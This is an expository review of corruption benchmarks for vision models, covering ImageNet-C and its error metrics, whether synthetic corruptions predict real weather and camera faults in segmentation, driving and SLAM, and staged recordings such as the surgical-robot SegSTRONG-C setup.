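# Corruption Benchmarks for Vision Models in Specific Applications: Construction, Validation and Use in Safety Assessment

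## Image corruptions, standard test sets and the safety question

A vision model is a program, today almost always a trained neural network, that takes an image and returns information about it, such as the name of an object, the outline of a tumour or the position of a pedestrian. Developers usually measure its accuracy on a test set of clean images, which are sharp and well lit. Images from cameras in use are often worse, because fog reduces contrast, dirt covers part of the lens, sensors add noise in the dark, and compression leaves blocky edges. A corruption benchmark measures how much accuracy a model loses under such disturbances, usually by degrading the clean test images in software and running the model on them again.

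*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known of these benchmarks, and claimed that it shows which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. This claim combines two uses that need different evidence. One is choosing the most robust of several models, and the other is deciding whether a model is safe enough for a specific camera, task and place.

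### What counts as a corruption

Mathematically, a corruption is a function c(x, θ) that takes a clean image x and parameters θ and returns a degraded image. θ is the quality setting for JPEG compression, the spread of the random values added to the pixels for Gaussian noise, and the density and shape of the cloud for fog. The parameters can include a random seed, so that the same fog setting gives each image a different cloud. Software applies a synthetic corruption to a clean image. A physical corruption is already present when the camera takes the picture, either because a tester deliberately smeared the lens or because of the weather.

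The corruption c must leave the right answer determinable from the degraded image. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) expresses a similar idea in probabilities. The distribution of the images, P(X), changes, while the relation between image and label, P(Y|X), stays the same. Strong corruptions can violate this condition. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out the strongest level of ImageNet-C because it often obscures the object. An error on an unreadable image does not show that a model is fragile, since nobody could have answered correctly. The error may still matter for safety, because a blinded camera should trigger a stop or a handover, but checking this requires a test of the fallback, not of recognition.

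Whether a corruption leaves the labels valid also depends on the task. ImageNet-C includes an "elastic transform" that stretches or contracts small regions of the picture. If the model only has to name the object, the label is usually still correct. In object detection, the model must also draw a box around each object, and the transform moves the object but not the reference box. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that part of the measured drop in performance then comes from this mismatch.

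An adversarial attack also alters an image without altering the right answer, but an attacker picks the alteration with a particular model in view. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the difference as two formulas. For a classifier f, images x with labels y, and a collection C of corruptions, corruption robustness is

average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y ),

which is the expected accuracy when corruptions turn up with roughly their real-world frequency. Adversarial robustness is commonly

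minimum over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ),

the accuracy that survives the worst small change δ within a budget b. A high average is compatible with a minimum near zero. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, add that effective adversarial noise depends on knowledge of the model under attack, whereas common corruptions can arise in any environment, whatever the model's architecture.

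Scene content is distinct from image corruption, since a model can fail on a clean image that shows an unfamiliar kind of bicycle. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) separates the concepts that a task is about from their surroundings, and divides the surroundings into distractor concepts and nuisance factors of appearance. Corruptions belong to appearance. Occlusion is a borderline case. *Bridging the Gap Between Computational Photography and Visual Recognition* (2019) counts people who suddenly walk into view among the sources of image corruption, along with weather and time of day. If a corruption is a fault in the picture, the term covers mud on the lens but not a lorry parked in front of a traffic sign.

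### The imaging pipeline

Disturbances enter at different points in the imaging pipeline, the path from the scene to the model's input. Becker and colleagues divide this pipeline into four stages: the environment, the optics and sensor, image processing and coding, and the transfer of the image through the system.

A frame from a roadside camera at night can be corrupted at several stages. Fog scatters the light before it reaches the camera and reduces contrast. The light then passes through the lens and a mosaic of tiny colour filters to the image sensor (*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, 2020). Few photons arrive in the dark, so the sensor's output is noisy. An image signal processor turns the raw readings into a picture by filling in colours, reducing noise, sharpening and compressing. According to *AQuA* (2021), a study of image quality in video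 analytics, lossy compression formats such as H.264 can cause blocking and blurring. Finally, bit errors on the way to the computer that runs the model can scatter wrongly coloured pixels over the frame, called impulse noise.

An image's appearance alone does not show at which stage it was corrupted. Defocus, motion and smoothing by the camera's own software all look like blur, but defocus blur depends on aperture and distance, motion blur depends on movement while the shutter is open, and software smoothing is often uniform across the frame. Becker and colleagues point out that a detector that withstands the "Gaussian blur" of a standard test set may therefore still fail under defocus or motion blur.

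The stages also interact. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, illustrate this with the photographer's "exposure triangle". In poor light a camera can open its aperture, lengthen the exposure or amplify the signal, which can cause shallow focus, motion blur or noise respectively. A real night image can have all three at once, and shortening the exposure may only replace blur with noise. Drenkow and colleagues argue that tests that apply each effect alone do not transfer easily to such images.

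### ImageNet-C as a template

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that has long been the standard test for image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote 15 corruption functions, in four groups, and applied them to its validation images.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
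| Digital | contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each function has five levels of strength, called severity levels and numbered 1 to 5, which makes 75 degraded versions of every image. A corruption suite is a chosen set of corruptions and their severity levels, together with the test set they are applied to.

Hendrycks and Dietterich specified that researchers should not train on the 15 test corruptions. Researchers may use other training data, ordinary augmentation such as cropping, and even other distortions. The rule exists because the benchmark is meant to measure how models cope with novel disturbances, and training on the test corruptions would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four more corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and colour saturation.

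To condense the 75 error rates into one number, they had to allow for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others for every model. They did so by dividing by the errors of a baseline, AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the tested model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and B(s, c) the baseline's. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [B(1, c) + B(2, c) + … + B(5, c)],

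and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE(c) over all corruptions in the suite.

Suppose a suite has only two corruptions, fog and motion blur. Averaged over the severity levels, the baseline's error rate is 0.8 on fog and 0.5 on blur, while the tested model's is 0.4 on both. The corruption errors are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for fog and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for blur, so the mCE is (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65. Papers often multiply by 100 and report 65. This means that the model's error rate is on average 65% of the baseline's, although the model misclassifies only 40% of the images.

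AlexNet scores 100 on this scale by construction. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, scored 76.7, but its clean error, the error rate on uncorrupted images, was also far lower than AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on this measure, meaning that corruption raised its error slightly more than AlexNet's on average. Relative degradation is a simpler measure that needs no baseline network. It divides the rise in a model's error by its clean error, so a model whose error goes from 0.2 on clean images to 0.3 in fog has a relative degradation of 0.5.

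Scores have since improved greatly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 for a simple classifier on top of a large pretrained image model. It is hard to tell how much of this progress is robustness to unfamiliar conditions, because many recent models are trained on huge collections of web images. Li and colleagues searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found pictures with the noise, blur, weather and compression effects of ImageNet-C. They also computed a statistical distance between sets of image features. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and their own benchmark, which uses six highly artificial distortions they devised. A model trained on LAION has therefore already been exposed to the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C, although nobody set out to break the rule against training on them.

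This is a real problem for anyone comparing learning methods, but much less of one for the operator of a camera. A model that handles fog because it was trained on foggy images still handles fog, provided that the test images were not among them.

### Ranking models and assessing one model

An mCE table compares how robust models are in general, but their ranking can change with the type of corruption. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) ranks 11 driving models on clean images and under nine corruptions. Snow reverses the order of 17 of the 55 possible pairs. One model falls from sixth place to last under fog and snow, and another climbs from seventh to second under snow.

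The task matters as much as the disturbance. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, carried the ImageNet-C template over to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, with 49 kinds of alteration in 133 settings. On MMBench, a question set that leans heavily on the picture, the model Qwen3-VL-30B had the best mCE at 62.9, and InternVL3.5-14B trailed at 92.0. On the more reasoning-oriented MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5-14B led with 85.0 to 89.0. (The two question sets have different baseline models, so only the order within each is comparable.)

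Whoever is responsible for a particular installation instead wants to know how often the model will fail in its deployment domain, meaning the places, conditions, equipment and tasks it is meant for. Vehicle engineers call this the operational design domain. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley on a draft UN regulation for automated driving, says a manufacturer must describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A UN forum has since adopted the first global rules for automated vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In aviation, the European regulator EASA wants evidence, including robustness testing, that an AI-based system performs safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Assessment for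 a specific domain is rarer elsewhere. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds that most assessments of algorithms audit general properties and ignore the conditions of operation.

A description of place and weather is not enough, because the equipment can fail inside the permitted area. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) includes a test set for camera-guided aircraft landing. It applies five corruptions to runway images to represent weather, lighting and hardware faults, but leaves the records of the aircraft's position and attitude unchanged. A monitor that compares only those records with the declared domain cannot detect the corruptions, because the aircraft is still inside that domain.

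Answering "how often" requires a failure rate, which is the probability that the model makes a specified error under specified conditions. A ranking does not provide this rate, since the best of eleven models may still perform too poorly to use. A generic benchmark suite provides only some of the information needed to estimate it.

The corruptions in a standard test set may not match the conditions at the site where the model is used. The 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C include snow and frost but not rain, which is covered only by the spatter effect in the extra set. A camera in an indoor warehouse will never be exposed to snow, but its lens may always be coated with dust, which ImageNet-C does not include.

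mCE also ignores how often each corruption occurs in the world. It weights all 15 equally, although the definition of corruption robustness weights them by frequency. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, also uses equal weights, and presents its overall score as the summary of one specified test mixture, which may differ from a real deployment. The mixture can greatly affect how often a model fails. In the earlier example with fog and motion blur, suppose a second model gets 64% of the foggy images and 25% of the blurred ones wrong. Its corruption errors are 0.8 and 0.5, so its mCE is 0.65, the same as the first model's. On a coast where 90% of disturbed images are foggy and the rest are blurred, the second model would fail on about 60% of them. If the proportions were reversed, it would fail on about 29%. The first model would fail on 40% in both cases.

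A severity level is a step in a program's settings, with no fixed relation to visibility in metres or the amount of dust on a lens. Level 3 of one corruption may also distort an image far more than level 3 of another. An error rate at level 3 therefore cannot be tied to particular real conditions until someone measures the conditions on site and matches the levels to them.

Errors also differ in their consequences, but the ImageNet error rate gives every wrong label equal weight, whether a model confuses two breeds of dog or mistakes a vehicle for something harmless. Harder test questions do not solve this. In one driving scene from *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a video reasoning benchmark, the three questions become less relevant to safety as they get harder. An average such as mCE can also hide a rare but severe failure, so Saxena and colleagues use it for ranking but assess deployment risk with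 worst-case measures.

Several kinds of evidence can each partly fill these gaps. Comparisons across many models show whether scores on synthetic corruptions correlate with performance on real images, and recordings of staged or naturally occurring disturbances show the images a camera produces under those conditions. Test suites built for a single application, with severity levels based on measurements and human judgement, more closely resemble conditions at the site. Statistical sampling can turn test results into a failure rate with an upper confidence bound, which is a limit calculated so that, over repeated tests, it is at or above the true rate with a stated probability.

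## Comparisons across many models: do synthetic scores predict real ones?

Software can corrupt a whole test set quickly, but building a real test set for fog means waiting for fog, photographing it and labeling the pictures. Researchers have therefore asked whether scores on synthetic corruptions can stand in for scores on real images. To check, they usually test a few dozen to about two hundred existing models on both a synthetic set and a real one. Each model's two scores are the coordinates of a point, and a correlation coefficient measures how closely the points follow a line.

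Pearson's coefficient r is 1 if all points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation and −1 if they lie on a falling line. Spearman's coefficient uses the models' ranks instead of their scores. If the scores follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, r also gives the chance that the better of two randomly chosen models on the synthetic set is also the better one on the real set:

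P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This is 50% for r = 0, 67% for r = 0.5 and 86% for r = 0.9.

Two real test sets rarely rank models in exactly the same order, so requiring a synthetic set to reach r = 1 is too strict. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) uses the agreement among real sets as the standard instead. It compares 24 face recognition models on seven real datasets and several sets of computer-generated faces. The best two generated sets had rank correlations above 0.85 with the real ones, only slightly below the agreement among the real sets. The worst averaged −0.52, so models that did well on it tended to do badly on real faces. Generated faces are not corrupted photographs, but this wide range suggests that synthetic test sets should not be treated as one category.

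### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made the largest early comparison in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, testing 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 corruptions and several adversarial attacks. The real conditions used only unmodified images, including those in ImageNetV2, which was collected by repeating the process used for ImageNet's test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

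Their main methodological point is that accuracy on clean images confounds such comparisons. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets, but loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to 78 standard models, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above this curve:

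ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose that models with 80% standard accuracy typically reach 70% on the shifted set, and those with 90% reach 78%. The first model then has an effective robustness of 5 points and the second of −2.

A method can raise ρ while making a model worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that a method produces in a given model. On a set of video frames, for example, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 models among them averaged −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy than expected, but they started from a lower accuracy, and an operator would have been better off with the ordinary version.

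On ImageNetV2, the curve fits the standard models almost perfectly (r² = 1.00), so their clean accuracy nearly determines their shifted score. Among the other models, effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24). The correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05. Taori and colleagues concluded that the usual synthetic averages are at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural shifts. They left open whether particular corruptions predict it better. Brightness and Gaussian blur correlated more strongly with some real shifts, but models trained on those two corruptions did not gain much effective robustness.

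We can infer little from this result about bad weather or dirty lenses, because ImageNetV2 is a new collection of ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and other colleagues tested directly whether synthetic blur predicts real blur. For *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), they searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 real blurry images from 100 classes. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every intervention that helped on ImageNet-C, including larger models, pretraining and more varied training images, also helped on these photographs. This is good evidence that synthetic tests predict what helps with real blur, but it comes from a small set and concerns only the direction of each effect, not its size.

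### Training images that resemble the test

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) offered a possible explanation for the disagreement. Developers often use augmentation, which means altering training images at random to give the model more variety to learn from. The rules of ImageNet-C forbid training on the test corruptions, but an augmentation can resemble a test corruption without being identical to it.

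In one experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained small classifiers with various augmentations, none of which included blur, and tested them on motion blur. Shifting and other geometric changes helped a lot, but colour changes did not help. Training overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaid shifted copies look much like motion blur.

To measure such resemblance, they represented each alteration t by the average change f(t) that it causes in the internal features of a trained network. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is

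d = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖,

which is the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest augmentation in a large sample. They used the closest one because networks learn even from rare examples. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Across 512 augmentation schemes, the rank correlation between this distance and the test error exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 standard corruptions. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

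If models are robust because their training augmentations resemble the test corruptions, they should be less robust to corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, chose the ten most unlike those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted their strength until a network with ordinary training had about the same error rate on them as on ImageNet-C.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar set |
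|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

On ImageNet-C, AugMix, which combines many simple alterations, improves on ordinary training by 8.9 points, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, improves on it by 8.8. On the dissimilar corruptions, the improvement falls to 5.3 points for AugMix and 1.1 for Patch Gaussian. Five models whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as their architecture or additional data, showed no consistent loss.

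Mintun and colleagues suggest that synthetic scores carry over to real disturbances when a network represents the synthetic and real disturbances similarly, and that Taori's and Hendrycks's groups may have compared pairs with different degrees of similarity. They did not test this on real images. They also recommend splitting the corruptions into a validation group and a dissimilar test group. Their suggestion gives buyers a reason to ask a model's developer about the training augmentations, because a low error on synthetic noise means less if the developer trained on similar noise and the camera's real noise is different.

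### Choosing corruptions that predict better

The choice of corruptions also affects the correlation. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, proposed a way to choose them based on overlap. Two corruptions overlap if training on one also protects against the other. To measure this, they trained three copies of a network: m₁ on images with corruption c₁, m₂ on images with c₂, and s on clean images only. With R(m, c) as a network's accuracy on corruption c divided by its clean accuracy, the overlapping score is

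O = max{ 0, ½ · [ (R(m₁, c₂) − R(s, c₂)) / (R(m₂, c₂) − R(s, c₂)) + (R(m₂, c₁) − R(s, c₁)) / (R(m₁, c₁) − R(s, c₁)) ] }.

Each fraction is the gain in R on one corruption from training on the other, divided by the gain from training on that corruption itself. Suppose that training on c₂ raises R on c₂ from 0.5 to 0.9, while training on c₁ raises it only to 0.7. The first fraction is then 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the second is 0.3, the two corruptions have an overlap of 0.4.

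Laugros and colleagues calculated this score for all pairs among 40 corruptions and sorted the corruptions into six categories. Most of the categories are easy to interpret, such as blurs, lighting changes or colour distortions. Tests on 21 ImageNet classifiers supported the grouping. The correlation between robustness to two corruptions averaged 0.67 when both came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different categories.

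They then generated thousands of suites and compared them with five real test sets. These were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, a set of sketches, a set of artistic renditions and a collection of photographs that earlier networks had misclassified. Three properties of a suite improved its average correlation with the real sets:

- **More categories.** With six corruptions in total, the correlation rose from 0.668 for two categories to 0.716 for six.
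- **Balance.** Suites of 12 corruptions fell from 0.740 to 0.680 as some categories came to dominate.
- **Size.** With all six categories equally represented, going from 6 to 18 corruptions raised the correlation from 0.716 to 0.748.

ImageNet-C's correlations averaged 0.702. They were higher than those of the new suites on ImageNetV2 (0.857 against 0.785) and lower on sketches and artistic renditions. The new suites' overall gain of 0.046 is small for a sample of 21 models, because a 95% confidence interval around a single correlation of 0.70 would run from about 0.38 to 0.87.

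Laugros and colleagues found 0.857 and Taori's group found 0.24 for the same real test set, but they measured different things. Laugros and colleagues correlated the drops in accuracy from clean to shifted images, for models ranging from a small ResNet to very large networks with extra training data. They considered the models' clean accuracies comparable enough for this. Taori's group used effective robustness, which removes the part of the shifted score that clean accuracy explains. On ImageNetV2, clean accuracy explains nearly all of the shifted score.

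The overlap criterion is useful beyond ImageNet because it shows when a suite counts similar corruptions more than once. For example, a suite with three kinds of noise and one colour distortion mostly measures robustness to noise. Representing each category of corruption equally is a sensible default only when nobody knows how often each will occur at the site.

### Segmentation in real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test for street scenes. It studies semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The usual score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region by the number in at least one of them, and then averages over the classes.

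All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. Agnihotri and colleagues list 26 combinations of architecture and feature-extracting network for this dataset, from a 2015 design to large recent ones. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images at severity 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. The real scores came from ACDC, which contains similar street scenes photographed in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

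The table gives their correlations and two quantities calculated from them. One is r², the share of the variation in real scores that a straight-line fit to the synthetic scores accounts for. The last column uses the formula for P(same order), which assumes normally distributed scores.

| Synthetic test | Real test | r | r² | Model pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.58 | 77% |
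| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.75 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.46 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 0.12 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 0.07 | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons, and that researchers need not photograph bad weather to make them. They cite the strong overall correlation, which is slightly stronger when each model is scored by its worst result on any of the 15 corruptions instead of its average. The correlation also holds for other measures of accuracy, with coefficients between about 0.69 and 0.86. They add that synthetic snow works well even though it looks quite different from real snow to a person, but acknowledge that fog and brightness are poor proxies. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group with 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, repeats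 the claim that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy.

"Reliable" overstates these correlations. An r of 0.759 leaves 42% of the variation in real scores unexplained, and the average over all conditions is of little use to an operator concerned with only one. For a foggy harbour, the relevant correlation is the one for fog, 0.349. With 26 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.65, so the data do not rule out that synthetic fog has no predictive value. Synthetic frost, an overlay of semi-transparent ice pictures, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption and a real condition with similar names may not have similar effects. ImageNet-C's fog also ignores each object's distance, which physical fog models take into account.

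A correlation can also be perfect even if every model does far worse on real data. Suppose three models have synthetic mIoUs of 70, 60 and 50, and real ones of 40, 30 and 20. The correlation is exactly 1, but each synthetic score overestimates the real one by 30 points.

### Clean accuracy as a common cause

The proxy claim is also in doubt because models with higher clean accuracy tend to do better on everything, so synthetic and real scores can correlate even if the corruptions add no information. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on familiar data strongly predicts accuracy on shifted data for a wide range of models and tasks, though less so for some synthetic corruptions. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, without subtracting the scores expected from clean accuracy.

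The partial correlation shows how much this could matter. With s for the synthetic score, w for the real-world score and k for clean accuracy, it is

r(s, w given k) = (r_sw − r_sk · r_wk) / √[(1 − r_sk²)(1 − r_wk²)].

If the synthetic and real scores each had a correlation of 0.6 with clean accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy would reduce the 0.759 correlation only to 0.62. With correlations of 0.85 instead, it would fall to 0.13, and the corruption test would add almost no information to an ordinary accuracy test.

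In *GRAPE-Bench*, 23 video models answered questions about videos with synthetic corruptions, the clean versions of the same videos, and 572 separate driving clips, most of them filmed in real rain, snow, fog or darkness. Across the models, accuracy on the driving clips has a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on the corrupted videos and 0.88 with accuracy on the clean ones. The corruptions were therefore not needed to predict the overall order of these models in bad conditions.

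Despite the correlation of 0.87, some pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on synthetic and real conditions. Gemma 4-31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points under each of the four synthetic driving conditions and lost to it by 5.2 to 7.4 points under each of the four real ones. Someone choosing between these two by synthetic score would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the real clips. Weather may not be the cause, because the real clips also show different scenes and come with different questions, and Cosmos-Reason2 may simply be better at those scenes.

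Differences between model families can inflate a correlation in a similar way. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* finds that segmentation models with transformer networks, a newer design, withstand corruptions much better than those with older convolutional networks. A sample that mixes the two can show a strong correlation merely because the newer models do better on both tests. An engineer's shortlist usually contains only recent models of similar quality, and the correlation among those may be much weaker.

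### Camera tracking: drift and lost tracks

*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, August 2026) examines visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), a task in which errors accumulate. A visual SLAM system estimates a camera's path from its video while building a map of the surroundings. The paper compares ORB-SLAM2, a classical system that follows distinctive points from frame to frame, with two systems based on neural networks, DPVO and DROID-SLAM.

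The researchers corrupted one long drive from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, with three types of corruption. Image-space corruptions, such as noise, blur and contrast, alter the frame as a flat picture. Geometry-aware corruptions, such as fog and rain, use the scene's depth or physical structure where applicable. Compound corruptions combine two effects, such as rain and contrast. Applying the corruptions at five severity levels produced 115 versions of the drive.

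The systems failed in different ways, which a single error figure would have hidden. ORB-SLAM2 often lost track and returned no usable path. It returned a usable path in 37 of 63 attempts with image-space corruptions, 15 of 23 with geometry-aware ones and 10 of 15 with compound ones. It failed at every tested severity of Gaussian noise, impulse noise and snow. DPVO and DROID-SLAM always returned a path, but under geometry-aware and compound corruptions the root-mean-square distance between estimated and true positions was often more than 100 metres, even after Thomas and colleagues had aligned the two paths as closely as possible.

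Explicit loss of tracking can trigger a fallback to another sensor, whereas a plausible but wrong position may pass unnoticed to the software that plans the vehicle's route. A benchmark that averages only the errors of completed runs would omit ORB-SLAM2's failures, and one that only counts completed runs would give the other two a perfect score. (Large errors also occurred without any corruption. On the 11 clean KITTI drives, ORB-SLAM2 had a median error of 8.2 metres but was 518 metres off on one of them.)

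The ranking of the two neural systems depended on the type of corruption. DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 image-space settings, while DROID-SLAM had it in all 33 geometry-aware settings and 14 of 15 compound ones. Thomas and colleagues ran both systems on real recordings from 4Seasons, a dataset of drives in different weather and light, to see which result holds.

| Compound corruption | Advantage on synthetic data | Real recording | Advantage on real data |
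|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with contrast | DROID-SLAM by 17.96 m | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM by 16.40 m |
| Fog with contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.27 m | Winter morning | DROID-SLAM by 5.15 m |
| Brightness with contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.51 m | Cloudy evening | DPVO by 10.85 m |

The order carried over in two of three conditions. Thomas and colleagues attribute the failure in the evening to effects that a uniform change in brightness leaves out, such as headlights, automatic exposure and sensor noise. They recommend a "proxy ladder" that starts with low-compute image-space corruptions for breadth, moves to geometry-aware ones that imitate the mechanism of interest, and ends with real recordings.

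Two matches out of three are weak evidence, though, because random ordering would produce at least two matches half the time. Each synthetic condition rests on one run over a single route, the real recordings come from other routes and another camera, and a margin of 2.27 metres is small compared with errors that often exceed 100 metres. More elaborate corruptions also did not always bring the result closer to the real one. Brightness alone and contrast alone, the simplest corruptions, favoured DPVO at every severity tested, as the real evening data did, whereas the geometry-aware low-light corruption favoured DROID-SLAM throughout.

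The experiments show more convincingly that the choice of corruption can reverse a purchasing decision. They also cast doubt on whether severity levels measure difficulty, since DROID-SLAM's error in geometry-aware rain fell from 111.9 metres at level 1 to 87.9 metres at level 5.

### Models trained on web images

Most models in the early comparisons were trained only on ImageNet. Many newer models were trained on web-scale data that already contains the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so a correlation measured on the older models may not hold for the newer ones.

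When Li and colleagues tested 58 models on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, accuracy levelled off near the top, although the same models differed widely on the team's own benchmark, LAION-C. If all candidates score nearly the same, chance features of the test set decide their order, and the synthetic ranking is then of little use for predicting the real one.

LAION-C restores the differences with artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from hundreds of small ones or covering it with stickers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on the same distortions, and its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on images cut into bent vertical lines. The distorted images therefore still contain enough information to be recognized. They also had 19 people classify images in 11,400 laboratory trials. The best models roughly matched the best human on three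 distortions and clearly beat that person on the other three, although people still did better on the vertical-line distortion at its strongest.

This makes LAION-C a better test of how models handle novelty, though it includes distortions that no camera lens produces, such as mosaics of small photographs. Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a proxy for unseen challenges, but only a comparison with real, unexpected camera faults could show whether its scores predict how models perform under them. For a known hazard such as condensation on a lens, a test that imitates condensation is more relevant than one built from distortions that no model has encountered before.

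### One model at one site

A correlation across a group of models predicts the real score of any single model with limited precision. If r is 0.759, the typical deviation of a model's real score from the fitted line is √(1 − 0.759²) ≈ 0.65 times the spread of real scores in the group. If the real mIoUs have a standard deviation of 10 points, a forecast for one model has a 95% range of about 13 points in either direction, even when the line is known exactly. Fitting the line also requires real test images, because synthetic scores alone do not determine its intercept or slope.

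The line may also fail for a model that its developer has tuned to synthetic data. *GRAPE-Bench* trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on synthetically corrupted videos. Moderate training raised its accuracy on the real clips from 76.7% to 81.1%. But two trained versions that differed only in the learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step changes the model, had almost identical accuracy on synthetic validation videos (87.4% and 87.3%) and reached 75.0% and 81.8% on the real clips.

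Correlations across models are most useful for screening. An engineer with forty candidate models for a camera in a snowy region can reasonably use synthetic snow to discard the worst of them, given the correlation of 0.867 that Agnihotri and colleagues found. The case for doing so is stronger if the correlation was measured on models of similar design and quality, for the specific disturbance, and holds after adjusting for clean accuracy. The published correlations for fog and darkness are too low to justify even screening.

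None of these comparisons gives a failure rate for the chosen model. They test many models on the same real images, whereas a site runs one model on images that vary with the weather, the time of day and the state of the lens. Testing more models would make the correlation more precise but would not add any images from the site's camera.

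## Recordings of real disturbances, staged and from the field

If testers use real images of smoke, fog or glare, they do not have to establish how well software imitates these effects. They can stage a physical corruption, for instance by running a fog machine in front of the camera, so they know what they changed. They can also collect images from ordinary use, which show the disturbances that occur at the site. However, testers can rarely tell from these images why a model failed on a particular image.

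### A surgical robot repeats its motion

Software that outlines the instruments in surgical video has to cope with smoke, blood and poor light. In footage of real operations, smoke appears where a heated instrument touches tissue, so smoky frames also tend to show the instruments in particular positions. If a model does badly on those frames, either the smoke or the position could be the reason. *SegSTRONG-C* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed this ambiguity by having a robot perform the same motion several times.

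An operator steered two arms of a da Vinci surgical robot by hand, with animal tissue in the background, while a computer recorded the movements. The robot then replayed the movements under different conditions, and an endoscopic camera filmed every replay. The conditions included smoke from a fog machine, bleeding simulated with fake blood, and low brightness from turning down the camera's light. Another replay changed only the background tissue.

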